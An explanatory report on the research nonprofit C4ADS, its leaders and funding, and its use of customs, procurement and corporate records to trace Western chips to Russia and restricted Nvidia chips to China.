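# C4ADS: its leaders and its investigations of chip and dual-use technology flows

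## What C4ADS is and who leads it

The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, known as C4ADS, is a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, D.C. Its analysts use public records to trace sanctions evasion, arms procurement, wildlife trafficking and other illicit trade, and share their findings with governments, journalists, companies and campaign groups. Two lines of this work examine how Western microelectronics reach Russia's weapons makers and how Nvidia processors that need a US export licence reach China.

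Newton Howard, a cognitive scientist, founded C4ADS in 2002, according to Whale Hunting, a newsletter about financial crime. He still sits on the board. According to C4ADS's *Board Alumni*, Jerrold Post, who had set up the CIA's unit for profiling foreign leaders, joined the board in 2004 to support the group's research on cognitive science and served until 2008.

C4ADS bases its current work on the premise, set out in its *About Us*, that smugglers and arms buyers use the same transport, banks and communications as everyone else, and so leave a trail of data. Staff gather company registries, customs data, court files, property records and satellite images, and sometimes travel to digitise paper company files. They load much of this into a search platform called Horizons, where an analyst can look up a company and follow links to its owners, shipments and any sanctions against it. Horizons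 held more than two billion records from over 900 sources in 2024, according to C4ADS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). C4ADS opened the platform to the wider investigative community in July 2025.

The largest share of C4ADS's spending in 2024, 19%, went to "counterproliferation and malign state influence", while wildlife trafficking and illegal fishing each received 14%. The budget has no separate category for chips.

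Government agencies are the most visible users of C4ADS's work. In 2024 C4ADS helped the State Department and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, build the case against Sahara Thunder, an Iranian company involved in Russia's drone production. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls on goods with military uses, acted against several Hong Kong companies that C4ADS and a Hong Kong democracy group had named. Journalists are the other large group of users. C4ADS counted 63 joint investigations with them that year, and worked with *The New York Times* to identify 12 state-affiliated Chinese bodies buying restricted Nvidia chips. Banks, insurers and shipping firms use C4ADS for training and for help screening customers.

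These tallies are C4ADS's own, and they are imprecise. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits its analysis with 71 sanctions designations, but outsiders cannot tell how much agencies relied on that analysis rather than their own intelligence. The report also gives the number of partner organisations as over 200 in one place and over 300 in another.

### Money and independence

C4ADS's revenue grew from about $0.5 million in 2011 to $5.8 million in 2018 and $15.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Center For Advanced Defense Studies Inc*, which collects figures from the organization's tax returns. Government grants supplied $6.9 million of the 2024 total, or 46%, and other contributions made up 22%, according to *The Center for Advanced Defense Studies*, a profile by Impala, a company that tracks nonprofits. Impala lists the Gordon and Betty Moore, Wildcat and Walton Family foundations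 among that year's donors and puts the largest single grant at a little over $508,000. Nearly all the rest, 31%, came from "program services", meaning fees for work done. US tax forms also put many government contracts in this category, so the government's share may be higher than 46%.

Federal audit data show the same pattern. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 362553* (2025) puts C4ADS's spending of federal awards in 2024 at $7.58 million, about half of its total spending. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407898* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $5.29 million, a fall of 30%. The 2025 auditors tested 60 payments and found one, under a State Department award, with no record of approval. They questioned no costs. The bookkeeping lapse is minor, and the drop in federal money probably matters more for an organisation this dependent on it.

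Nothing in these accounts suggests that a funder has dictated C4ADS's conclusions. Funding is more likely to influence its choice of subjects. The State Department gives C4ADS money and uses its research, and C4ADS counts US sanctions among its successes. It therefore has good reason to look for breaches of American rules and less reason to ask whether the rules are wise. In the 2024 annual report, Varun Vira, the executive director, appealed for "unrestricted donor funding", which staff could spend on subjects they chose themselves. C4ADS still criticises the agencies that pay it. Its fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes gaps in BIS's enforcement.

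The best way for a sceptical reader to judge C4ADS's claims is to check the source documents, but C4ADS does not always publish them. The fact sheet cites the Chinese contracts behind its main examples only as "C4ADS Data Holdings, available upon request", so anyone who wants to check those examples has to ask C4ADS for the contracts first.

### The leadership

David Johnson, a US Special Forces veteran, was executive director for most of the period of growth. On 7 October 2024, board chair April Foley (2024) announced that Johnson had resigned after 15 years. She gave no reason. The board had asked Vira, formerly the chief operating officer, to take over immediately as "CEO". C4ADS has since used the older title. Vira signed the annual report of March 2026 as Executive Director, and *C4ADS Announces New Partnership With the Research Institute for Democracy, Society* (Shereikis, 2026) used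 the same title in October 2026. The institute is a Taiwanese national think tank on technology policy, set up in 2023.

Vira was Chief of Analysis, overseeing investigations into narcotics, hidden assets, wildlife trafficking and conflict finance, and then chief operating officer, the post listed for him in the tax returns for 2016 to 2023. Before that he consulted for the World Bank and worked in the office of John Kerry, then a senator, and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He has degrees from Syracuse and George Washington universities. His staff page (C4ADS, *Varun Vira*) lists four publications, none of them about chips. Three deal with ivory and wildlife crime, and the fourth argues for wider use of public information in conflicts short of open war. *Using open data to combat transnational criminal networks* (Vira and Hansen, 2016), an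 article for the World Customs Organization's magazine, is an early statement of the method. The 2024 tax return lists the co-author, Jessica Hansen, as Director of Development.

That return, the latest to name the senior staff, shows Angela Brujell in charge of operations, Joe Barnard of finance and Evangeline Hines of personnel. It lists Faith Horner, Hugh Bradshaw and Krista Rasmussen as program directors and James de Lorimier as director of the data program.

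Foley became chair on 6 April 2022 and still held the post in July 2026. She was once the US ambassador in Budapest, and she has also been first vice president of the Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that finances American exports. She also spent 17 years as an executive at PepsiCo. Her predecessor, Richard Wirt, sat on the board from 2006 to 2022 and chaired it from 2010. Wirt founded the software group at the chipmaker Intel in 1982 and expanded it to 3,000 people. In 2007 he was chief scientist at In-Q-Tel, an investment group that supports the US government.

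In March 2026, the board had 11 voting members, and the executive director attended without a vote. C4ADS had ties to government through its board as well as its finances. The board included a retired deputy commander of US Special Operations Command, a Justice Department special agent, and a former assistant secretary of state for Africa.

### The analysts

Naomi Garcia joined C4ADS in January 2021 and works on illicit trade, proliferation networks and technology transfer, according to her C4ADS staff page, which was current in April 2026. Her work includes trade between China and Russia, the subject of the C4ADS report *Trade Secrets*. She previously did due diligence at TD International, where she assessed the risks of corporate networks in secretive jurisdictions. She has a master's degree in international economics from Johns Hopkins.

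Jason Arterburn, who worked on Chinese corporate networks, has left C4ADS. In March 2021 he was its Program Director for Counterproliferation, overseeing work on China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, according to his witness biography (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Jason Arterburn*, 2021). He later directed its program on state-sponsored threats (C4ADS, *Jason Arterburn*) before moving to Palantir, the data-analysis company. In 2026 he was a fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to his profile there, his C4ADS team supported 388 policy and enforcement actions (CNAS, *Jason Arterburn*). Palantir also provides the software C4ADS uses to manage its data, according to C4ADS.

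Mishel Kondi was a senior analyst in May 2026, covering AI chip smuggling, surveillance technology and critical minerals. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 government-approved projects in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of western China, for references to data centres, and found projects that specified American and Taiwanese hardware. Kondi studied history at Middlebury College and Chinese in Beijing, Yunnan and Taiwan, and was taking a master's degree at Georgetown.

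On 26 December 2023 China sanctioned Nicole Morgret, a former C4ADS analyst who had investigated companies in Xinjiang. It also sanctioned Kharon, a Los Angeles firm that identifies sanctions risks, and its investigations director, Edmund Xu. Fortune (2023) reported that China barred Morgret and Xu from entering the country, froze any assets they had there and forbade Chinese organisations and individuals to deal with them. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called the measures retaliation for the US government's yearly report on human rights in Xinjiang. C4ADS attributed them to Morgret's research into the businesses and trade behind the repression of Uyghurs, and said it was proud of that research.

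Areddy (2023), in *China Imposes Sanctions on U.S. Data Firm*, noted that by then Morgret had moved to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Morgret was sanctioned despite having left C4ADS. BNN Bloomberg described the sanctions as largely symbolic, because the targets were unlikely to have much business or property in China. That seems right about the assets, but the entry ban seems more than symbolic. Arterburn and Kondi both did part of their training at Chinese universities, and a ban could hurt a younger analyst who expects to need to return to China.

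### Controls, sanctions and what a record can prove

An export control bars the sale of listed items to certain countries, buyers or uses, or requires a licence first. Much of what BIS controls is dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For example, the same type of chip can be used in a household appliance or a missile. A restricted AI chip is a processor used for AI that needs a US licence for export to China, as Nvidia's A100 has since October 2022. Whether a chip is restricted depends largely on its performance. Kondi found Nvidia RTX 4060 cards specified for a monitored school campus in Xinjiang, but these were below the performance threshold and could be sold to China without such a licence.

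Sanctions apply to particular parties. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can block nearly all dealings with a named person or company, including bank transfers and sales of ordinary goods such as office chairs, though some of its listings are much narrower. BIS's Entity List combines features of sanctions and export controls. It names foreign parties, as sanctions do, but restricts only the export of controlled US goods to them without a licence. People often use the terms interchangeably, and C4ADS itself has written of BIS "sanctioning" companies.

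China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has an OFAC listing but says it still runs data centres in the United States. Kondi recommends adding it to the Entity List as well. A listing can also miss a company's affiliates. In September 2026 Asia Times reported that the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced AI chips.

For Russia, the US and its partners keep a shorter list of common high priority items, the goods they judge most useful to Russian weapons makers. Its first tier is four customs codes for integrated circuits, which Russia cannot make itself and few manufacturers produce, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*.

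Goods on either list often travel through a third country. This is called transshipment, and it is an ordinary and frequently lawful part of trade. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow. Both have happened in Hong Kong. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that Hong Kong's exports of integrated circuits to Russia doubled to around $400 million in 2022, and that many of the transactions broke US export controls. A shipping record shows the route goods took, but whether they were diverted depends on who received them and what licence, if any, covered them. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), a report on Nvidia chips reaching China, lists its Southeast Asian shipments under "Diversion and/or Transshipment", which leaves it partly open whether they were diverted.

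Other kinds of record have similar limits. Mirror trade data, which reconstructs one country's exports from its partners' import records, depends on what importers declared. Company papers may name a director without naming the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the firm. A procurement record, such as a tender, award notice or contract, shows what an institution sought or agreed to buy. C4ADS found a record of a Chinese state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, awarding a contract for four A100s. The contract is good evidence of a deal, but it does not establish that the chips arrived, who exported them or when they left. The date matters because any A100 that entered China before October 2022 arrived before the restriction existed.

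A US prosecutor would have to fill those gaps and also show that no licence covered the export and that the defendant broke the law wilfully. BIS keeps licensing information confidential, so an analyst working from public sources can seldom tell even whether the export was licensed. Kondi's report therefore carries a disclaimer that naming a company does not imply it broke any law. An investigator can use such a record as a lead when deciding whose invoices and bank records to demand, and a manufacturer can use it to question a distributor. BIS needs less proof than a court and can add a company to the Entity List on reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests.

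## Customs records: tracing dual-use goods and chips to Russia

China stopped publishing detailed trade records around 2018, and the data that vendors still sell omit the foreign buyer's name, so Chinese export records are of little help in tracing what Chinese companies sell to Russian arms makers. C4ADS instead uses mirror trade data, meaning the import declarations of China's trading partners, including Russia. These have often been easier to obtain.

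### The method of *Trade Secrets*

*Trade Secrets* (Garcia, July 2022) explained the method and tried it on China Poly Group, a state-owned conglomerate of more than 2,900 companies that deals in weapons, consumer electronics and art, among other things. C4ADS analysts first gathered import and transshipment records from countries that trade with China and merged them with data they already held, for a total of more than 500 million records.

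They then drew up a list of companies to search for, starting with firms on government lists such as OFAC's sanctions list and BIS's Entity List. They used Chinese company registries to add majority-owned subsidiaries and sister companies that shared a current or former officer with a listed firm. Shared officers are especially useful in a group like Poly, where following ownership alone leads up to the parent and back down to thousands of companies, many with no connection to weapons. Shared officers point to the few that the same people run. The analysts also collected each company's Chinese and English names, translations into languages such as Russian, and nicknames such as "PTI" for Poly Technologies, Inc.

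Customs records contain many misspelled names, so an exact search would miss many shipments. The analysts therefore compared names using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes, additions or deletions needed to turn one name into another. They divided this distance by the length of the name in the customs record, because one wrong letter matters more in a short name, and kept matches with a ratio below 33%.

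If a customs record names the exporter as "POLY TECHNOLOGY", it takes three edits to reach "POLY TECHNOLOGIES": changing the Y to I and adding E and S. The recorded name has 15 characters, counting the space, so the ratio is 3/15, or 20%, and the name still counts as a match. "SCHUCO POLYMER TECHNOLOGIES", an unrelated company, has 27 characters in its name. Garcia gives its distance as 12, but a direct count gives 10, with seven deletions for "SCHUCO" and the space after it and three for "MER". The ratio is 44% on Garcia's figure and 37% on the direct count, both too high for a match.

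The formula alone cannot have found every match. Garcia's example of an ambiguous match is "P Aviation Tech Inc", for Poly Aviation Technologies, Inc. Without punctuation, the two names are 11 edits apart, which is 58% of the shorter name's 19 characters and far above the cutoff. The analysts presumably found this match through one of the shortened names on their search list. Garcia calls the method reproducible, but anyone repeating it would need that list as well as the formula.

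The search left about 150 possible exporter names. Analysts checked each by hand, threw out the false matches and compared addresses where a name remained doubtful. They then looked for supporting evidence in company websites, news reports and other documents.

### Radar and helicopter parts

C4ADS found 281 shipments from three Poly companies to Russia's defence sector between 2014 and 2022. Poly Technologies, on the Entity List since 2014, sent 268 of them to Almaz Antey, a Russian state arms maker that OFAC sanctioned the same year. At least 16 contained klystrons, vacuum tubes for long-range radar transmitters. In January 2022, a month before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Poly Technologies sent Almaz Antey antenna parts for the radar of the S-400, Russia's long-range air defence system.

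A subsidiary, Poly Aviation Technologies, accounted for two shipments, and Surpass Commercial for the other 11. Surpass and Poly Technologies own no part of each other, but the search for shared officers showed that a former director of Surpass chaired Poly Technologies. Surpass also sent equipment to the same defence company in Kazan as the other two firms.

These records are good evidence of a long trading relationship, but weaker evidence that China was supplying Russia with new military technology. The S-400 is a Russian system, so parts for its radar may have been going back to the manufacturer for repair. One of Poly Aviation's two shipments was a helicopter rotor component that the company had earlier imported from a Russian factory. Garcia describes the trade as illicit but identifies no American technology in the goods. Without such technology, US export controls would not normally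 apply to a sale from China to Russia.

Garcia (2023) examined Poly Technologies' shipments to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, using a database that had grown to about 1.5 billion records. Russian import data through the end of 2022 showed 21 shipments, all between June and November. Twenty went to the Ulan-Ude Aviation Plant and one to United Engine Corporation, both state-owned and under Western sanctions. Fourteen of the 21 contained helicopter or engine parts. Three of those were labeled for the Mi-8AMTSh, an assault helicopter that Russia has flown in Ukraine, ten for a transport version that can be converted into it, and one only for "Mi" helicopters. More than a third of Poly Technologies' shipments of such parts to Russia since 2014 took place after the invasion began.

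Garcia warns that some of these goods may have been Russian-made parts being sent back to Russia. In the year or so before the war, Poly Technologies sent Russia 27 shipments marked for warranty repair, though none contained Mi parts. The wartime parts could also have been spares left over from China's earlier purchases of Russian helicopters. The difference matters because resold spares may help keep Russian helicopters in the war, whereas parts sent for repair would be for China's own fleet. The timing makes resale plausible, but 14 shipments are too few to confirm it.

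Chinese state media called early reports of military shipments "totally false", and Beijing officially maintained that it had given Russia no military assistance. In April 2023, Garcia thought Beijing had dropped its denials. But in early 2026, the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, still described China's answer as "Nothing to see here", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The denial and the customs records may both be accurate if Beijing does not count selling or returning helicopter parts as assistance.

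### Chips through Hong Kong

Unlike parts whose labels name a helicopter, most chips carry no strong hint of where they will end up, so researchers have mostly added up chip shipments by customs code. The best-known C4ADS figures come from Russian customs records and cover only 2023.

From January to June 2023, Hong Kong firms shipped microelectronics worth about $528 million to Russian companies, according to data C4ADS supplied to Bloomberg. Most came from foreign subsidiaries of American and European manufacturers. Bloomberg Law's *Chips From Texas Instruments, Others Flow to Russia Despite Ban* (2023) named Texas Instruments and Analog Devices as the biggest makers of the American chips involved. Both companies said they had stopped shipping to Russia and had not authorised the resales.

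Bickett (2024) used C4ADS data in *Beneath the Harbor*, a report for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a campaign group. Between August and December 2023, Hong Kong firms shipped goods worth $1.973 billion to Russian buyers, including $750 million of common high priority items. The $750 million covers only the priority codes among the 25 largest categories of goods, so the full amount was higher. Much of it was not chips. The largest category was network equipment, at $214 million, while the four codes for integrated circuits add up to about $354 million.

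A Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributed the nearly $2 billion in goods to over 200 firms. But Bickett counted 206 firms in a much smaller sample, the $63.7 million in Western- or allied-made priority goods that arrived in December. The number of firms behind all the goods over the five months was probably much larger.

Piraclinos Limited advertised itself as a seller of charcoal and fertiliser, but a customs record in the sample shows that in December 2023 it shipped over $2.5 million of integrated circuits and other priority goods to VMK, a Russian electronics supplier under US sanctions. Bickett searched Russian records for 2022 and 2023 and found no shipments of charcoal or fertiliser from Piraclinos.

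Shipments of priority items to Russia through Hong Kong then fell by 28% between January and May 2024, and those through mainland China by 19%, according to the US Commerce Department official whom Reuters interviewed. The official credited enforcement and talks with manufacturers, but declined to release the data. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. India's monthly exports to Russia of one group of priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from no more than about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. They dropped to $7 million in September, after the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly series from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) treat the drop as a sign of how effective the threat of sanctions on banks can be.

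### Prices and quantities

The cost to Russia is a fairer test of the controls than whether they stopped every chip, which was never realistic. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, analysed customs data with Natalie Simpson of C4ADS for *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, published in April 2024. Miller wrote that successive sanctions had forced Russia to pay nearly twice the pre-war price for semiconductors. Over 80% of the chips Russia had bought since the start of the war came directly from China, mostly through ordinary trade.

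*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) reports that, in Russian customs data, the value of imported integrated circuits rose after the invasion while their net weight fell slightly. Higher prices are the simpler explanation, though a shift towards more expensive types of chip could produce the same pattern.

The July 2026 edition of KSE's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) uses a different measure, comparing what Russia pays with what other buyers pay. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China charged its other customers for priority goods, a premium of about 300%. The premium was smallest in the two tiers that include chips and wireless equipment. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war, and the gap appears to have narrowed recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock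 caution that such results depend heavily on method. The "nearly twice" estimate is therefore reasonable for the first two years of the war, but it is a poor guide to what Russia pays for chips now.

The evidence on quantities is contradictory. Kossek and Stewart found that, according to exporting countries' figures, Russia's imports of integrated circuits in 2022 and 2023 were a third to a half of the pre-invasion level. Russian import records instead show an increase, from between $50 million and $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021 to about $200 million a month in mid-2023 and close to $300 million that December. The Russian records are probably more accurate for those years. Exporters who fear sanctions have reason to hide sales to Russia, and the KSE researchers accept that their own totals, which rely on exporters' figures, are too low. The controls therefore seem to have increased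 Russia's spending on chips more than they reduced its supply.

The export bans had a larger effect across the wider range of sanctioned goods. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues matched Russian customs data to the bans of 35 countries. Imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023 relative to unsanctioned products, even after counting goods that arrived by new routes. Rerouting offset about half of the direct loss. Chips may have fared better than the average product because, as Kossek and Stewart point out, they are small, easy to resell and cheap to smuggle.

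### What customs records miss

A customs entry records only what someone chose to declare. According to German court records described by ICIJ, a Hong Kong intermediary shipped an Italian-made drilling head to a Russian buyer in 2024 as "working tools". Sellers can also leave out details. Four American brands' share of Russia's integrated circuit imports by value fell from 60.6% in 2022 to 40.5% in 2023, but the number of entries with no brand rose, so some of that decline may be concealment. The recorded country can also be misleading. In some datasets, Hong Kong's shipments seem to collapse from March 2023 while those from Malaysia, Taiwan and other places grow. Kossek and Stewart checked the suppliers' addresses and found that Hong Kong firms were still behind almost all of this trade.

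Other shipments are missing from the data entirely. Smugglers do not declare their goods, and the United Arab Emirates, the source of roughly 5% of Russia's priority imports in 2023, publishes no product-level trade statistics. Risinger and colleagues also note that Hong Kong and mainland China legitimately buy so many chips from the West that nobody can identify Russia's share in the totals.

The final user is usually the hardest thing to establish. Almaz Antey and the Ulan-Ude plant imported under their own names, but many chips go to a distributor or a short-lived front company. For *War Machine* (2024), a C4ADS report on computer-controlled machine tools, the analyst Allen Maggard took the tax numbers of Russian importers from customs data and looked them up in public procurement records to find those that sold to the defence industry. In some cases, leaked tax records showed whether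 the dealings had continued after the invasion. Maggard also traced a machine that appeared in a promotional video from the arms maker Burevestnik. The video showed it cutting fins for a mortar round, and its visible model number pointed to a Taiwanese manufacturer.

An importer's link to an arms plant suggests where a particular machine went but does not prove it, because the importer may have civilian customers too. Maggard could rarely see how the tools had reached the third country from which they entered Russia. Investigators of chips can also use Ukraine's public database of foreign components from captured or destroyed weapons. Finding a chip in a wrecked missile proves its final use but seldom reveals which shipment it came in.

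### After 2023

Russia no longer publishes product-level customs data, and the unofficial datasets that researchers relied on are incomplete after 2023, according to Risinger and colleagues. The analyses by Egorov and by Kossek and Stewart end in December 2023, as do the Hong Kong totals from C4ADS.

KSE's mirror data give the broadest picture for 2025 and 2026. Russia's imports of common high priority items have fallen by more than half in value since before the invasion, and China supplies about 75% of what remains. Hong Kong has replaced Western countries as the main source of processors and several other integrated circuits, which Risinger and Hilgenstock take as a sign that many are still Western products. The fall is probably smaller than it looks. In October 2026 the tracker's third edition compared export statistics with individual import transactions, and KSE's *Official trade statistics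 may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) reports that the official figures may miss some of the trade.

Partial customs records still support narrower findings. In February 2026, ICIJ reported that Bickett's organisation had studied seven traders in Hong Kong and mainland China. One of them, Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, handled nearly $28 million of Western technology together with its sister company between 2022 and 2024, and no government had sanctioned it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle counted at least $108 million of Nvidia hardware entering Russia since February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026).

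A study of Belarus that C4ADS publicised in 2026 drew on delivery data that the Belarusian Investigative Center (BIC), a group of journalists, obtained from someone in the logistics sector. Mickevich reports in *From Belarus with war* that 58 Belarusian enterprises sent 41 Russian arms manufacturers goods worth at least $1.2 billion between February 2022 and August 2025. The annual value doubled between 2022 and 2024, and 29 of the suppliers were not under Western sanctions. Outsiders cannot check the delivery data, but Ukrainian military intelligence told BIC that equipment from the largest supplier, Peleng, had been found in captured Russian weapons.

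Little of this trade was in chips. The chipmaker Integral shipped about $13 million of microcircuits, diodes and transistors, roughly 1% of the total, while Peleng, which makes targeting and reconnaissance optics, accounted for $875 million. Only about $800,000 of Western goods went the other way, from Russia to the Belarusian suppliers.

C4ADS had a small part in the study. C4ADS's *BIC Investigation Reveals $1.2 Billion Belarusian Weapons Supply Network* calls BIC a partner and attributes the findings to BIC. BIC credits the Ukrainian outlet Slidstvo.Info and two Belarusian groups with helping, and quotes Maggard only as an outside expert. Maggard told BIC that tracing supply chains had become slow and difficult because Russian records were increasingly restricted.

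C4ADS's own recent work on Russia has also moved beyond customs data. In *Airborne Axis*, Al-Ghusbi and Rousseau used leaked records to map the deal that brought production of Iranian-designed drones to Russia. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, October 2026) examines Chinese-Russian cooperation on advanced weapons, including the design and manufacture of semiconductors.

Other researchers study sellers' advertisements. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Advertisements can reveal a trade long before customs data do, but they are weaker evidence because a reseller may advertise chips it does not have.

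## Purchase, shipping and ownership records: tracing Nvidia chips to China

Chinese universities, state institutes and even army units publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some of these documents name the Nvidia chip the buyer wants. Investigators can therefore often start with the final user, whom Russian customs data frequently do not identify.

For an article that *The New York Times* published on 4 August 2024, C4ADS searched over 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. It identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Several were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories.

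Trade records suggested one route to China through Vietnam. A Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and it also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. C4ADS did not report finding any particular server in both sets of shipments, so the records were a good lead but did not prove diversion.

*Covert Compute*, by Mishel Kondi (C4ADS, September 2026), draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company papers, and describes three pathways by which restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users.

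### University purchases

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. According to C4ADS's July 2026 fact sheet, the chips were often hidden in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming.

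One of the purchases was the contract for four A100s that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) awarded to Unigroup Guoxin. CAICT, which belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wanted the chips for a "refined communications management platform". C4ADS found in corporate records that Unigroup Guoxin was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with state links. It also found that Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor on 24 June 2026, at least five months after the contract.

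Nobody has shown where Unigroup Guoxin got the A100s. Its sale to CAICT probably broke no Chinese law. Trade in export-controlled chips is legal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

The fact sheet's other three examples are weaker. Peking University's health science centre awarded a contract for an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. C4ADS points out that US export controls cover the networking hardware, but the listed items include no AI chip. Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server, but its make is not stated. Shanghai Maritime University had issued a tender for two A800 data-centre chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded a contract.

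C4ADS does not say whether its total of 56 chips includes those 12. It describes the 56 as chips that institutions "procured", which suggests that it excluded the 12. If it included them, the institutions bought 44. Only the unpublished contracts would show which number is correct.

Journalists using the same kind of record have found more recent purchases. A university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). By December 2025 Washington was allowing H200 sales to vetted Chinese customers, so a contract for H200s is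 no longer suspicious in itself, though it still is when the buyer is a university on the Entity List.

### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Procurement records seldom show how a chip reached China. To trace the route, Kondi used trade data from countries along the way, while the researchers who studied Russia relied mainly on mirror trade data from the country of arrival. C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each.

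These shipments are small. Case figures collected by Epoch AI imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, an average shipment would contain ten or eleven chips, and all 50 together would contain about 540.

Kondi counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. C4ADS therefore writes that its figures "almost certainly understate" the trade. That seems right, although BIS may have licensed some of the shipments.

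Another investigative group, AEOW/INPACT (2025), had already used export data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through Vietnam and Malaysia. That makes the routes more credible, though both studies draw on commercial trade data and may share some records.

### Megaspeed

In June 2024 the Malaysian company Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million worth of servers containing Nvidia H800 chips. That one shipment was worth nearly twice as much as all 50 shipments in *Covert Compute* combined. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company. Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. C4ADS's own work on Megaspeed concerns its ownership.

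US law would have barred these sales if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. The company began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road split off the Singapore business, which became Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). For its first eight months, Megaspeed listed Alice Huang as managing director. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. The reporters relied on C4ADS's analysis and two corporate databases to trace Huang's and 7Road's ties to Chinese investors and technology companies.

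On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, its Singaporean director. Reporters who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told them that Tan was never in the office, most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese. *Covert Compute* concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. That caution is justified because the records establish Megaspeed's Chinese origins and connections, but not that anyone in China owns or controls it today.

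Trade records also show what Megaspeed bought. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, the California subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres can buy Nvidia chips freely because it is a US company.

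None of these records shows a chip moving from Malaysia to China. The suspicion that some went there rests partly on an inspection in September 2024, when a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Some companies are known to show inspectors their chips and then ship them elsewhere. The chip counts also differ. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to figures quoted by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check.

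As of October 2025, US officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence of it. Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. US rules generally allow this, so heavy Chinese use of Megaspeed's computers would not prove that chips had been moved to China.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement on the Department of Justice's website (2026). In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that diversion took place. As of 11 November, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department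 Request* (2026). Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. In November 2026 it called the assertions in press reports "not supported by verifiable evidence" and announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). The company also said that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025.

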